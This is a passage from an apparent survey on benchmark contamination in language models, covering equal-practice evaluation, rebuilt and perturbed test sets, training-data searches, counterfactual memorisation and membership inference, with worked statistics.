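The last two rows help separate the effect of practice from that of memorised answers. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations) by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, the newer models had no significant advantage. Listing the options and asking for a choice, as MMLU does, produced a large gap on the same questions. Removing the list of options from MMLU almost eliminated the gap there. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not clearly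 have more knowledge.

The older models caught up by training on other questions, which they should not have been able to do if the pattern came from memorising only the letters of the right answers. Such memorisation would otherwise produce the same pattern.

Equal practice also changed the ranking of model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, and all the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Afterward, the three families performed about equally well for the amount of computation used to train them. The Pythia results show that failing a test can be poor evidence of inability. Without the practice, older models started to score above chance on MMLU at around 10²² training operations, about what it took to train a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, the threshold was about 6 × 10²⁰, about what it took to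 train one with 410 million.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that evaluators give every model the same amount of practice for a test instead of trying to prevent practice. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

### Training every model before the test

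Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, with 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set for up to five epochs, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They chose the best version of each using separate validation items, then scored it on the benchmark's test set.

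Train-before-test gives the models equal preparation for the task by fine-tuning them, then scores them on held-out questions. Scoring them on the fine-tuning items instead would let differences in memorisation distort the ranking again. The method doesn't remove an advantage that a model gained earlier by memorising the test questions, although the fine-tuning might weaken it.

The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. It improved most noticeably for NQ-Open, a test of factual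 questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Fine-tuning seems to reveal an order that already existed among the models. To test whether it instead produced the agreement by imposing its own order, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models without chatbot training, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78). For models with chatbot training, τ was only 0.51, which the researchers expected because such training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

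The result may not apply to every kind of test. Only two of the 24 benchmarks required the model to write out an answer, and the study excluded six other benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in over 20% of the models.

### Practising on the test questions without their answers

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned several copies of a small mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from a different dataset. Their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16 points.

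Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The first stage trains the model on a single problem with a known answer, which mostly teaches it the format. The second stage trains it on the test questions without the answers. The model attempts each question several times, and the training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer.

The model is then scored on questions it has trained on, which would normally make the score suspect. So Wang and Heckel trained models on one half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost perfectly correlated, and those on the unseen half were only slightly lower. A score on training items was good evidence of performance on new ones here because the training did not reveal the right answers. The check can't rule out earlier contamination, because both halves have been public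 equally long and a model could have memorised answers from both during pretraining.

The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those groups had reported that their versions scored about 27 points higher on average than the original. Once all the models had received the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. Only a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

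Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their method trains the original model on mathematics problems, so it may instead have taught that model the same skills that the other groups had taught their versions. The final scores would be similar under either explanation. The original figures also came from different papers, so differences in test settings could account for part of the 27 points.

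### Potential and present ability

People who use a model as released don't benefit from what it could do after fine-tuning. If one model answers medical questions well today and another would do so only after fine-tuning on thousands of them, a clinic that can't fine-tune should choose the first. Giving both models the same fine-tuning before comparing them could hide that difference.

Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction. Their method measures what they call "model potential", and they recommend using it alongside ordinary testing, which they consider the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use. They argue that potential matters more when developers are choosing a model to adapt or deciding which partly trained version to continue with.

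They also argue against simply picking the benchmark closest to the user's own task. Without equal practice, even benchmarks meant to measure the same skill rank models differently. The average τ among the mathematics benchmarks was 0.55 before practice and 0.84 after. No benchmark matches a real application exactly, so users always have to generalise to some extent. Many organisations also adapt models before using them.

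These replies are convincing for organisations that fine-tune, but less so for the many people who use a chatbot without fine-tuning it, because for them poor preparation is a real defect. The method is also hard to apply to commercial models whose providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers for this, but an evaluator who has to compare such models still needs another method.

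### How much training it takes to top a leaderboard

Leaderboards often combine many tests into one ranking, so exposure to a few of them may not change the order. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to move a given model into first place. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which each test is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a test is like bribing that voter to rank one model first.

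Whether training on test items can lift a model past the leader depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. With a simple average, a large gain on one test can make up for small deficits on many others. Suppose a model averages 50% on 24 tests and the leader averages 70%. The model needs 24 × 20 = 480 more points to catch up. If it scores 50% on every test, training on one test can add at most 50 points, so training on ten can be enough.

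A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each test, averaged over all the tests, so the margin doesn't matter. A model that beats half the others on each of 24 tests has a win rate of 50%. Coming first on one of those tests instead would raise its win rate by only about two percentage points. To match a leader with a win rate of 95%, it would have to come first on 22 of the 24 tests.

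Gordienko and colleagues made the calculation for every model on two real leaderboards. One covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the other covers 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The table shows how many subjects or tasks the median model would need.

| Way of combining scores | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
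| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

They also prove that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because with 24 tasks a computer can check all of the roughly 17 million possible sets.

The researchers used existing scores and didn't train any models. They assume that training on a test can put a model first on that test and doesn't affect its scores on other tests. Either assumption can fail. The Gaperon models still fell short of perfect scores on the tests they were trained on, and they improved on a test outside the training mix.

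The median also gives little information about the models most likely to compete for first place. If the leaderboard uses a simple average over 24 tests, a model one point behind the leader needs only 24 more points in total to catch up. Training on a single test where it now scores 70% could be enough.

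## Testing with new and altered items

Equal practice makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much of a score comes from memorising particular questions. An evaluator can measure this by testing the model on other items that require the same ability and comparing the two scores. If a model gets 90% of an exposed test right but only 60% of an equally hard new one, exposure probably accounts for about 30 points of the first score.

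The replacement items can differ from the exposed ones in several ways. The table shows what an evaluator can conclude if the score stays the same.

| Replacement items | The score did not depend on | It may still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written items of the same kind | Stored answers to the old items | Habits that suit only this type of test |
| Items published after training ended | Stored copies of these items | Older problems that closely resemble them |
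| Reworded items | The exact wording | A stored answer, recognised from the meaning |
| Items with changed numbers | The stored answer | A stored method of solution |
| Items with changed logic | The stored method, applied unchanged | Training on similar variations |

Testing with newly written items can't detect shallow generalisation, because shallow generalisation raises the score on the new items as well as on the training items. A drop in score is more difficult to interpret than a stable score, since the replacement items may be harder than the originals.

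### Allowing for harder items

To find out how much harder the new items are, an evaluator can give both tests to reference models that never trained on the old items. Subtracting their drop from the suspect model's drop gives

excess drop = (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score).

Suppose the suspect model falls from 90% on the exposed items to 78% on the new ones, and the reference model falls from 80% to 76%. The excess drop is 12 − 4 = 8 points. Without exposure, the suspect model would have scored about 82% on the old items.

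Each of the four scores has a sampling error. A score p on n items has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of independent scores add. The four values of p(1 − p) sum to 0.604. With 1,000 items in each test, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.604/1,000), or about 5 points, so the 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 items, the margin is about 11 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. The real margin is usually somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong.

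The calculation also assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They may instead reduce the odds of a right answer by the same proportion. The reference model's odds fell by about 21%, from 4 to about 3.17 (76/24). The same proportional fall would take the suspect from 90% to 87.7%, so the excess drop would be 9.7 points instead of 8. This uncertainty is smallest when the reference models are about as capable as the suspect. Such models can be hard to find, because the models that certainly had no exposure to the test are often ones trained before it came out, which are usually weaker.

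### Rebuilt test sets

Image-recognition researchers tried this approach before language models made contamination a common worry. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and three co-authors collected new test images by following ImageNet's original procedure, then tested models published over many years on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

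These models hadn't trained on the old test images, but researchers might have reused those images so often that they selected models to suit them. If so, the models with the best old scores should have lost the most accuracy on the new images. They didn't, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The old scores were therefore poor estimates of accuracy on the new images but good evidence of how the models ranked.

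Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, similarly rebuilt a language-model test. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems matched to GSM8K, all written by people so that no language model could introduce familiar text. A second group of people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Only 1,419 of the first 2,108 problems passed this check. Further quality checks and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers removed another 214.

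The researchers then checked the matching in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem. People picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, which suggests that the new set is no harder.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

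The last check supplies the reference drop for the calculation above. It is weaker than it looks because both models are far less capable than the models under suspicion. A model that solves almost nothing will score about the same on two tests even if one is much harder. Fourteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate difference in difficulty.

The models with the largest gaps scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both. The leading models may still have seen GSM8K in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely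 to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If so, the leading models' GSM8K scores were good evidence of performance despite the exposure.

Even a model with a large gap could have real ability. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Models with larger gaps also tended to give GSM8K's text a higher probability, as we would expect if they had trained on it, but there were clear exceptions. One mathematics model had one of the largest gaps even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they gave the text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore think some of the gaps came from training on similar problems or from choosing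 model versions by their GSM8K score.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that imperfect matching could explain the gaps equally well. It proposes testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart from superficial features. If the classifier's accuracy is close to 50%, the matching probably worked.

*ConStat* (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It estimated a contamination effect of 8.2 points for the 72-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen 1.5, which scored 86.35% on HellaSwag. However, the paper's definition of contamination can include preparation for a benchmark's style as well as leaked items.

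These results are now historical, because developers have since replaced nearly all the models tested. The method is still in use, but a rebuilt test set stays new only while it is kept out of training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first and promised to release it by June 2025. They also held back a few extra problems in case sending the others to commercial models leaked them.

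### Items newer than the model

An evaluator who can't commission new problems can use ones published after the model was trained. Yearly competitions are convenient because the problems come from the same source each time, although one year's problems may be harder than another's.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether they could reproduce the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, but for none of the 30 in AIME 2025. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, completed none from either year, so the 2024 problems weren't simply more predictable.

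Given the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen completed 56.7% of the 2024 problems and 16.7% of the 2025 problems, a fall of 40 points. Llama completed 13.3% and 10.0%, a fall of 3.3 points. Some endings are evidently easy to guess, so Llama is useful as a reference model here too. Subtracting its fall from Qwen's leaves about 37 points that predictable endings don't explain.

The evidence was stronger on MATH-500, whose problems are older. The researchers compared them with 100 problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a test that its developers update with new problems. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer after seeing only the first 60% of the problem.

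| Model | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.6% | 2.0% | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.4 |

The excess drop is about 50 points, with a margin of about 6. Mathematical ability can't explain it, since a problem without its ending usually doesn't contain enough information to be solved. Qwen must have learned many of these problems from its training data. But this doesn't show that it would fail them if it hadn't seen them in training.

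The finding mattered because other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with a reward that was 1 or 0 with equal probability. The likely explanations were that the training helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers, or that Qwen was so good at mathematics that almost any further training helped.

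To separate them, the researchers generated new arithmetic expressions of any chosen length, with random numbers and operations. Qwen's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased. On these expressions, only correct rewards produced reliable gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the odd result. Their evidence makes contamination a likely cause, but the new test changes the task as well as the model's exposure to the items. Evaluating a long expression is different from solving a competition problem in words, and random rewards might help with one but not the other. The base model also scored much worse on MATH-500 when prompts used the official chat format, and part of the gain from training only brought it back to its score without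 that format.

### Changing names and numbers

Altered items have an advantage over new ones because each original is a control for its altered version. Rewording alone exposed the memorised solutions in the MATH experiments. Changing the numbers as well makes a memorised answer useless but can make the arithmetic harder.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary, then tested 25 models on 50 versions of each, or 5,000 problems. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% on the originals to 82.1% on the altered versions. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Scores stayed much closer to the original scores when only the names changed than when the numbers changed.

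They suggested that the drops in score could reflect contamination, and hypothesised more broadly that language models copy reasoning steps from training data instead of reasoning logically. Contamination fits the results for some of the models, but the size of its effect is uncertain. A few of the published figures look wrong. For example, the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B both score 74.6% on the altered problems, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points.

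The main dispute is over whether the differences in scores are statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 scores on altered sets with the original score as if the original score were exact. Scores on the 50 sets typically varied by about 3 points, so their average has a standard error of only about 0.4, and even a one-point difference would count as significant. But the original score comes from just 100 questions, so its standard error is about 3 points for a model that gets 88% right. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that their results would not be significant under a test that treats both scores as uncertain.

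Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again. For each model, they fitted

log-odds of a right answer = aⱼ + bV + cγ,

where aⱼ is how easy template j is, V is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and γ measures the size of the numbers in the problem. It is the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so replacing 40 with 400 adds 1. If b is negative, the model does worse on altered problems than the numbers alone would predict.

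The altered problems had larger numbers than the originals. Before Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. After the adjustment, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For phi-2, it also disappeared when the model wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so the problem was probably calculation. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only two models for which the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

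This reanalysis weakens the claim that all models depend on familiar versions, but it doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected. A test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. All the models were also older and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) allows a useful comparison between training and test problems. It uses 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds made a simple change to each problem, usually to the numbers, so that the same method would still work but give a different answer.

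Developers are free to train on MATH's training problems, so models are more likely to have learned from those than from the test problems. The changes were of the same kind in both groups. We can therefore apply the difference-in-drops calculation to a single model, with the test problems as the reference. The last column of the table gives the drop on training problems minus the drop on test problems, with an approximate 95% margin.

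| Model | Training problems: original | Training problems: changed | Test problems: original | Test problems: changed | Excess drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 28 ± 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% | 11 ± 15 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 7 ± 16 |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 3 ± 7 |

For MetaMath-13B, the score on the original training problems was very poor evidence of performance on new ones. The model solved about a third of the originals but only about 7% of the changed versions, and its scores on both versions of the test problems were also close to 7%. For o1-mini, the score on the training problems was a good guide to its scores on the other three sets. The two models in between had excess drops that would be important if real, but there are too few problems to tell whether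 they are.

The test problems are also public, so some models may have trained on them. In that case, the comparison would underestimate the effect of exposure.

### Changing the logic

A model that still solves problems after their numbers are changed may have memorised a method and be applying it to any problem that looks familiar. To test for this, Huang and colleagues made a second version of each problem, with a small change to the text that stopped the original method from working. All 18 models did much worse. o1-mini scored 78.5%, compared with 95.0% on the simple changes, and GPT-4o scored 39.4%, compared with 62.0%.

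These drops alone are weak evidence of memorisation, because the researchers deliberately made the problems harder. The kind of mistake can be more informative. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the changed version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. If the three are in consecutive seats, the second presenter has a one in three chance of being in the middle, so the answer is 1/36.

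Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes came from treating the new problem as the old one. Giving the original problem's answer is stronger evidence of a stored solution than making an arithmetic error.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 mistakes from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. The sample is small, and their definition of memorisation covers more than success that depends on a particular training item. A model might have learned the method from other problems, or missed the new condition, as human solvers do when they read too quickly.

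Testers can also add information to a problem that the old method still solves. Mirzadeh and colleagues inserted irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. The accuracy of o1-preview fell from 92.7% on altered problems without such details to 77.4% on problems with them, and models often subtracted the five kiwis. This shows that the models were easily distracted, but it isn't good evidence that they had memorised the original problems, because both sets in this comparison were altered.

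### Inconsistent answers

Some evaluators count the items that a model solves in the original form but not in an altered one. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses this idea to score memorisation on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. A generator can change either the logic of a puzzle or its wording and then recalculate the answer. The memorisation score is

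accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change).

If a model solves 90% of the original puzzles and still solves 60% of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is the share of puzzles it solved only in their original form.

However, an unreliable model can get a high memorisation score without having memorised anything. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, original or altered, and each attempt is independent. It will solve the original but fail the altered version in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, which gives a score of 0.16.

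The opposite result will be just as common. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model will solve only the original in about 160 and only the altered version in another 160. Memorising the originals increases only the first number. The drop in average accuracy, which is zero here, is the difference between the two numbers divided by the number of pairs. Average accuracy is therefore the better measure, provided the evaluator includes the originals that the model failed. If the evaluator altered only the ones it solved, accuracy would appear to fall from 100% to 80% by chance alone.

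Leading models are still often unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four closely related versions. Because the questions were new, the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

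On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions, their average fell to 85.8%. A fall of this size needs no special explanation, because a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would give four right answers in a row only 88.5% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which also points to ordinary weaknesses.

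Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in four attempts, so these failure rates aren't typical of easy questions. But the study shows that failing a slightly different version of a question doesn't by itself prove memorisation. To distinguish memorisation from inconsistency, an evaluator can run both versions several times. If a model solves the original in ten out of ten attempts and an equally hard altered version in only five, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If it solves each in seven out of ten, the model is probably just inconsistent.

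### Wrong answers in the new test

New and altered items may also have wrong answer keys. Old benchmarks have errors too, but researchers have had years to find them. Even experts make mistakes when they write difficult questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The reviewers judged the official answer incorrect or physically impossible for 16.

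Reference models also help when the new test's answer key contains mistakes. Suppose 5% of the new test's answers are wrong, the old test has no errors, and the tests are otherwise equally hard. If the models' answers never match the mistakes, a suspect model that would really get 90% right loses 4.5 points, and a reference model that would get 80% right loses 4. The mistakes cause most of the suspect's drop, but they add only half a point to its excess drop over the reference model.

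This correction fails if the mistakes affect the two models differently. For instance, errors may be concentrated in the hardest questions, which only the stronger model can answer correctly. Evaluators therefore need to check the answers, ideally by having somebody solve each problem independently, as was done for GSM1k. If they check only the questions a model was marked wrong on, they will miss cases where it matched an incorrect answer in the key.

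### Do private tests last longer?

Keeping new items private should prevent developers from training on them by accident. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Nearly half showed high or very high saturation, with no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, which seems at first to suggest that keeping items private has little effect.

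Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error.

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the error as if a test with n items had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 1,000 items. Calculating the error from about 32 items gives a saturation of 0.93, which they class as very high, while using all 1,000 gives 0.09, which they class as low. The two methods ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same class. The share that counts as saturated depends heavily on which item count is used.

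The comparison between public and private tests is also very uncertain, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of four were saturated, for example, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study found no evidence that privacy delays saturation, but it could easily have missed even a large effect.

More importantly, saturation and contamination are different. Models can reach similarly high scores because they have all mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a sign of real progress. A leaked benchmark can also remain unsaturated if some models have memorised more of it than others. So even if private and public tests did saturate equally fast, memorised answers could still inflate private scores less than public ones.

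The researchers suggest that secrecy stops helping once developers know what kind of questions a test contains and can train for them. This is plausible, because practice for a type of test can raise scores considerably even when no items have leaked. A test that stays private can therefore rule out memorised answers, but models trained for its format can still score higher. To keep distinguishing the best models, evaluators also need enough items to detect small differences, and harder questions once most models can answer the old ones.

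## Searching the training data and probing the model

New test items can show how much a score depends on exposure, but somebody has to write them and match their difficulty to the old ones. Evaluators can also look for exposure by searching the training data for the test items or, if they can't access the data, by working out from the model's behaviour what it was trained on.

### Searching for copies

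Most searches look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, needed texts that the open model OLMo 2 had never seen, so they checked each candidate in four steps:

1. Build an index of the training data that can quickly look up any run of words.
2. List every run of 13 in the candidate. A text of 50 words has 50 − 13 + 1 = 38 of them.
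3. Calculate the share of these runs that occur anywhere in the training data.
4. Reject the text if the share is 20% or more.

An evaluator can check a test item in the same way. The method finds exact copies but can miss a copy with a few small edits. If somebody changes the 13th, 26th and 39th words of a 50-word question, all 38 of its 13-word runs contain a changed word, and the overlap can fall from 100% to zero.

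The search can also flag items that never leaked, because unrelated texts share phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, for seven-word runs from held-out texts. On average, they found 32.5% of the runs from Wikipedia passages and 76.9% of those from GitHub code. Longer runs match by accident less often, but some still do. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) cite a stock question from the American law school admission test that begins "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". A match on that wording suggests that the training data contain questions of this type, but not necessarily this question.

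An embedding search, like the one by Spiesberger and colleagues, can find reworded copies that standard filters mostly miss. An embedding model turns the training passages and test items into vectors, or lists of numbers, and the search ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to each test item. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b, a·b/(|a||b|), is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A person or another language model then reads the closest passages and decides whether any of them gives the item away.

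The result depends on that final judgement, since passages on the same topic also get similar vectors. Converting trillions of tokens takes a lot of computation, so a search may cover only a sample of the data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A sample of that size has a 1% chance of including the only copy of an item, and about a 10% chance of including at least one of ten copies. Finding no copy in such a sample is therefore very weak evidence that the full data contains none.

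### Comparing clean and overlapping items

After a search, evaluators can split the benchmark into overlapping and clean items and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 overlapping items right and 70% of 800 clean ones, for an overall score of 72%. If exposure caused the whole difference, it added 10 points on a fifth of the items, or 2 points overall.

However, nobody assigned the items to the two groups at random. Questions that appear often on the web may concern well-known facts or standard exercises, which a model would get right more often anyway. This may explain part of the gap that Godey and colleagues found on HellaSwag.

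A reference model that never trained on the items can correct for this. If it gets 76% of the overlapping items right and 70% of the clean ones, about 6 points of the original 10-point difference come from easier questions. Exposure then added about 4 points on the overlapping items, which are a fifth of the test, so it raised the overall score by about 0.8 points. With so few items, even the 10-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points.

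The comparison can also understate the effect of exposure. If many of the "clean" items have reworded copies in the training data that the search missed, exposure raises the score on both groups and the difference shrinks. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, also found training data leaking into the official test splits of several public language datasets.

### Counterfactual memorisation

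To measure the effect of exposure directly, we would compare models that trained on an item with otherwise similar models that did not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define memorisation of item i as

mem(i) = P(right on item i, trained with it) − P(right on item i, trained without it).

Other researchers call this counterfactual memorisation. The probabilities are measured over repeated training runs, which differ because training is partly random. If 95% of the models trained with an item get it right and 40% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so more than half of the success on that item depended on exposure. If 93% of the models trained without the item got it right, the score would be only 0.02, even with the same exposure.

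This gives a simple formula for the effect of contamination on a benchmark score, as long as exposure to one item doesn't help with others:

inflation = share of items exposed × average counterfactual memorisation of those items.

Suppose 30% of a benchmark leaked. If the leak raised accuracy on those items by an average of 55 points, it added 16.5 points to the overall score. If it raised accuracy on them by only 1 point, it added 0.3 points. Proof of exposure shows only that some items leaked, so the score could be badly inflated or almost exactly right.

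Measuring the second factor takes a lot of computation. For a dataset of 50,000 items, leaving out one item at a time and repeating each run 100 times would take 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. About 1,400 networks trained on any given image and about 600 did not, so the same networks provided an estimate for every image. If networks got an item right 95% of the time when they had trained on it and 40% when they had not, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.02.

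About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. This supports Feldman's theory that networks need to memorise rare cases to do well on new data.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), measuring success by the share of next tokens predicted correctly. They trained 400 small language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Unusual texts, such as an announcement in capital letters, scored up to about 0.65. Two news reports that followed the same template, with different company names and prices, scored only about 0.04 because removing one left many similar reports in the data.

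The same can happen with a leaked test question. If a model's training data contain ten versions of the question, leaving out one will barely change the model's answer, even if the model would fail if all ten were left out. To measure the effect of the leak, researchers have to leave out every version. They can't train hundreds of copies of a leading model, so most direct evidence about language models comes from smaller experiments like those of Bordt and colleagues.

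### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether the model was trained on a particular text. The simplest method checks whether the model's loss on the text is low. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so other methods adjust for difficulty. One divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, and another subtracts the loss of a different language model.

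Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and no AUC was above 0.6 except on GitHub code.

They found two main reasons. Pythia was trained on a huge number of texts, most of them only about once, and the texts outside the training data shared many phrases with those in it. Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they compared texts written before the model's training ended with texts written later. A method can separate those groups by date without detecting whether the model was trained on a text.

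Stronger methods might have done better, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. This method compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with that text and some without. They trained more than 4,000 reference models. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained for one epoch on a compute-optimal amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. These figures suggest that a single exposure reveals little, even with a method that an outside evaluator could rarely afford.

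Repetition made detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters for two epochs on half the data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

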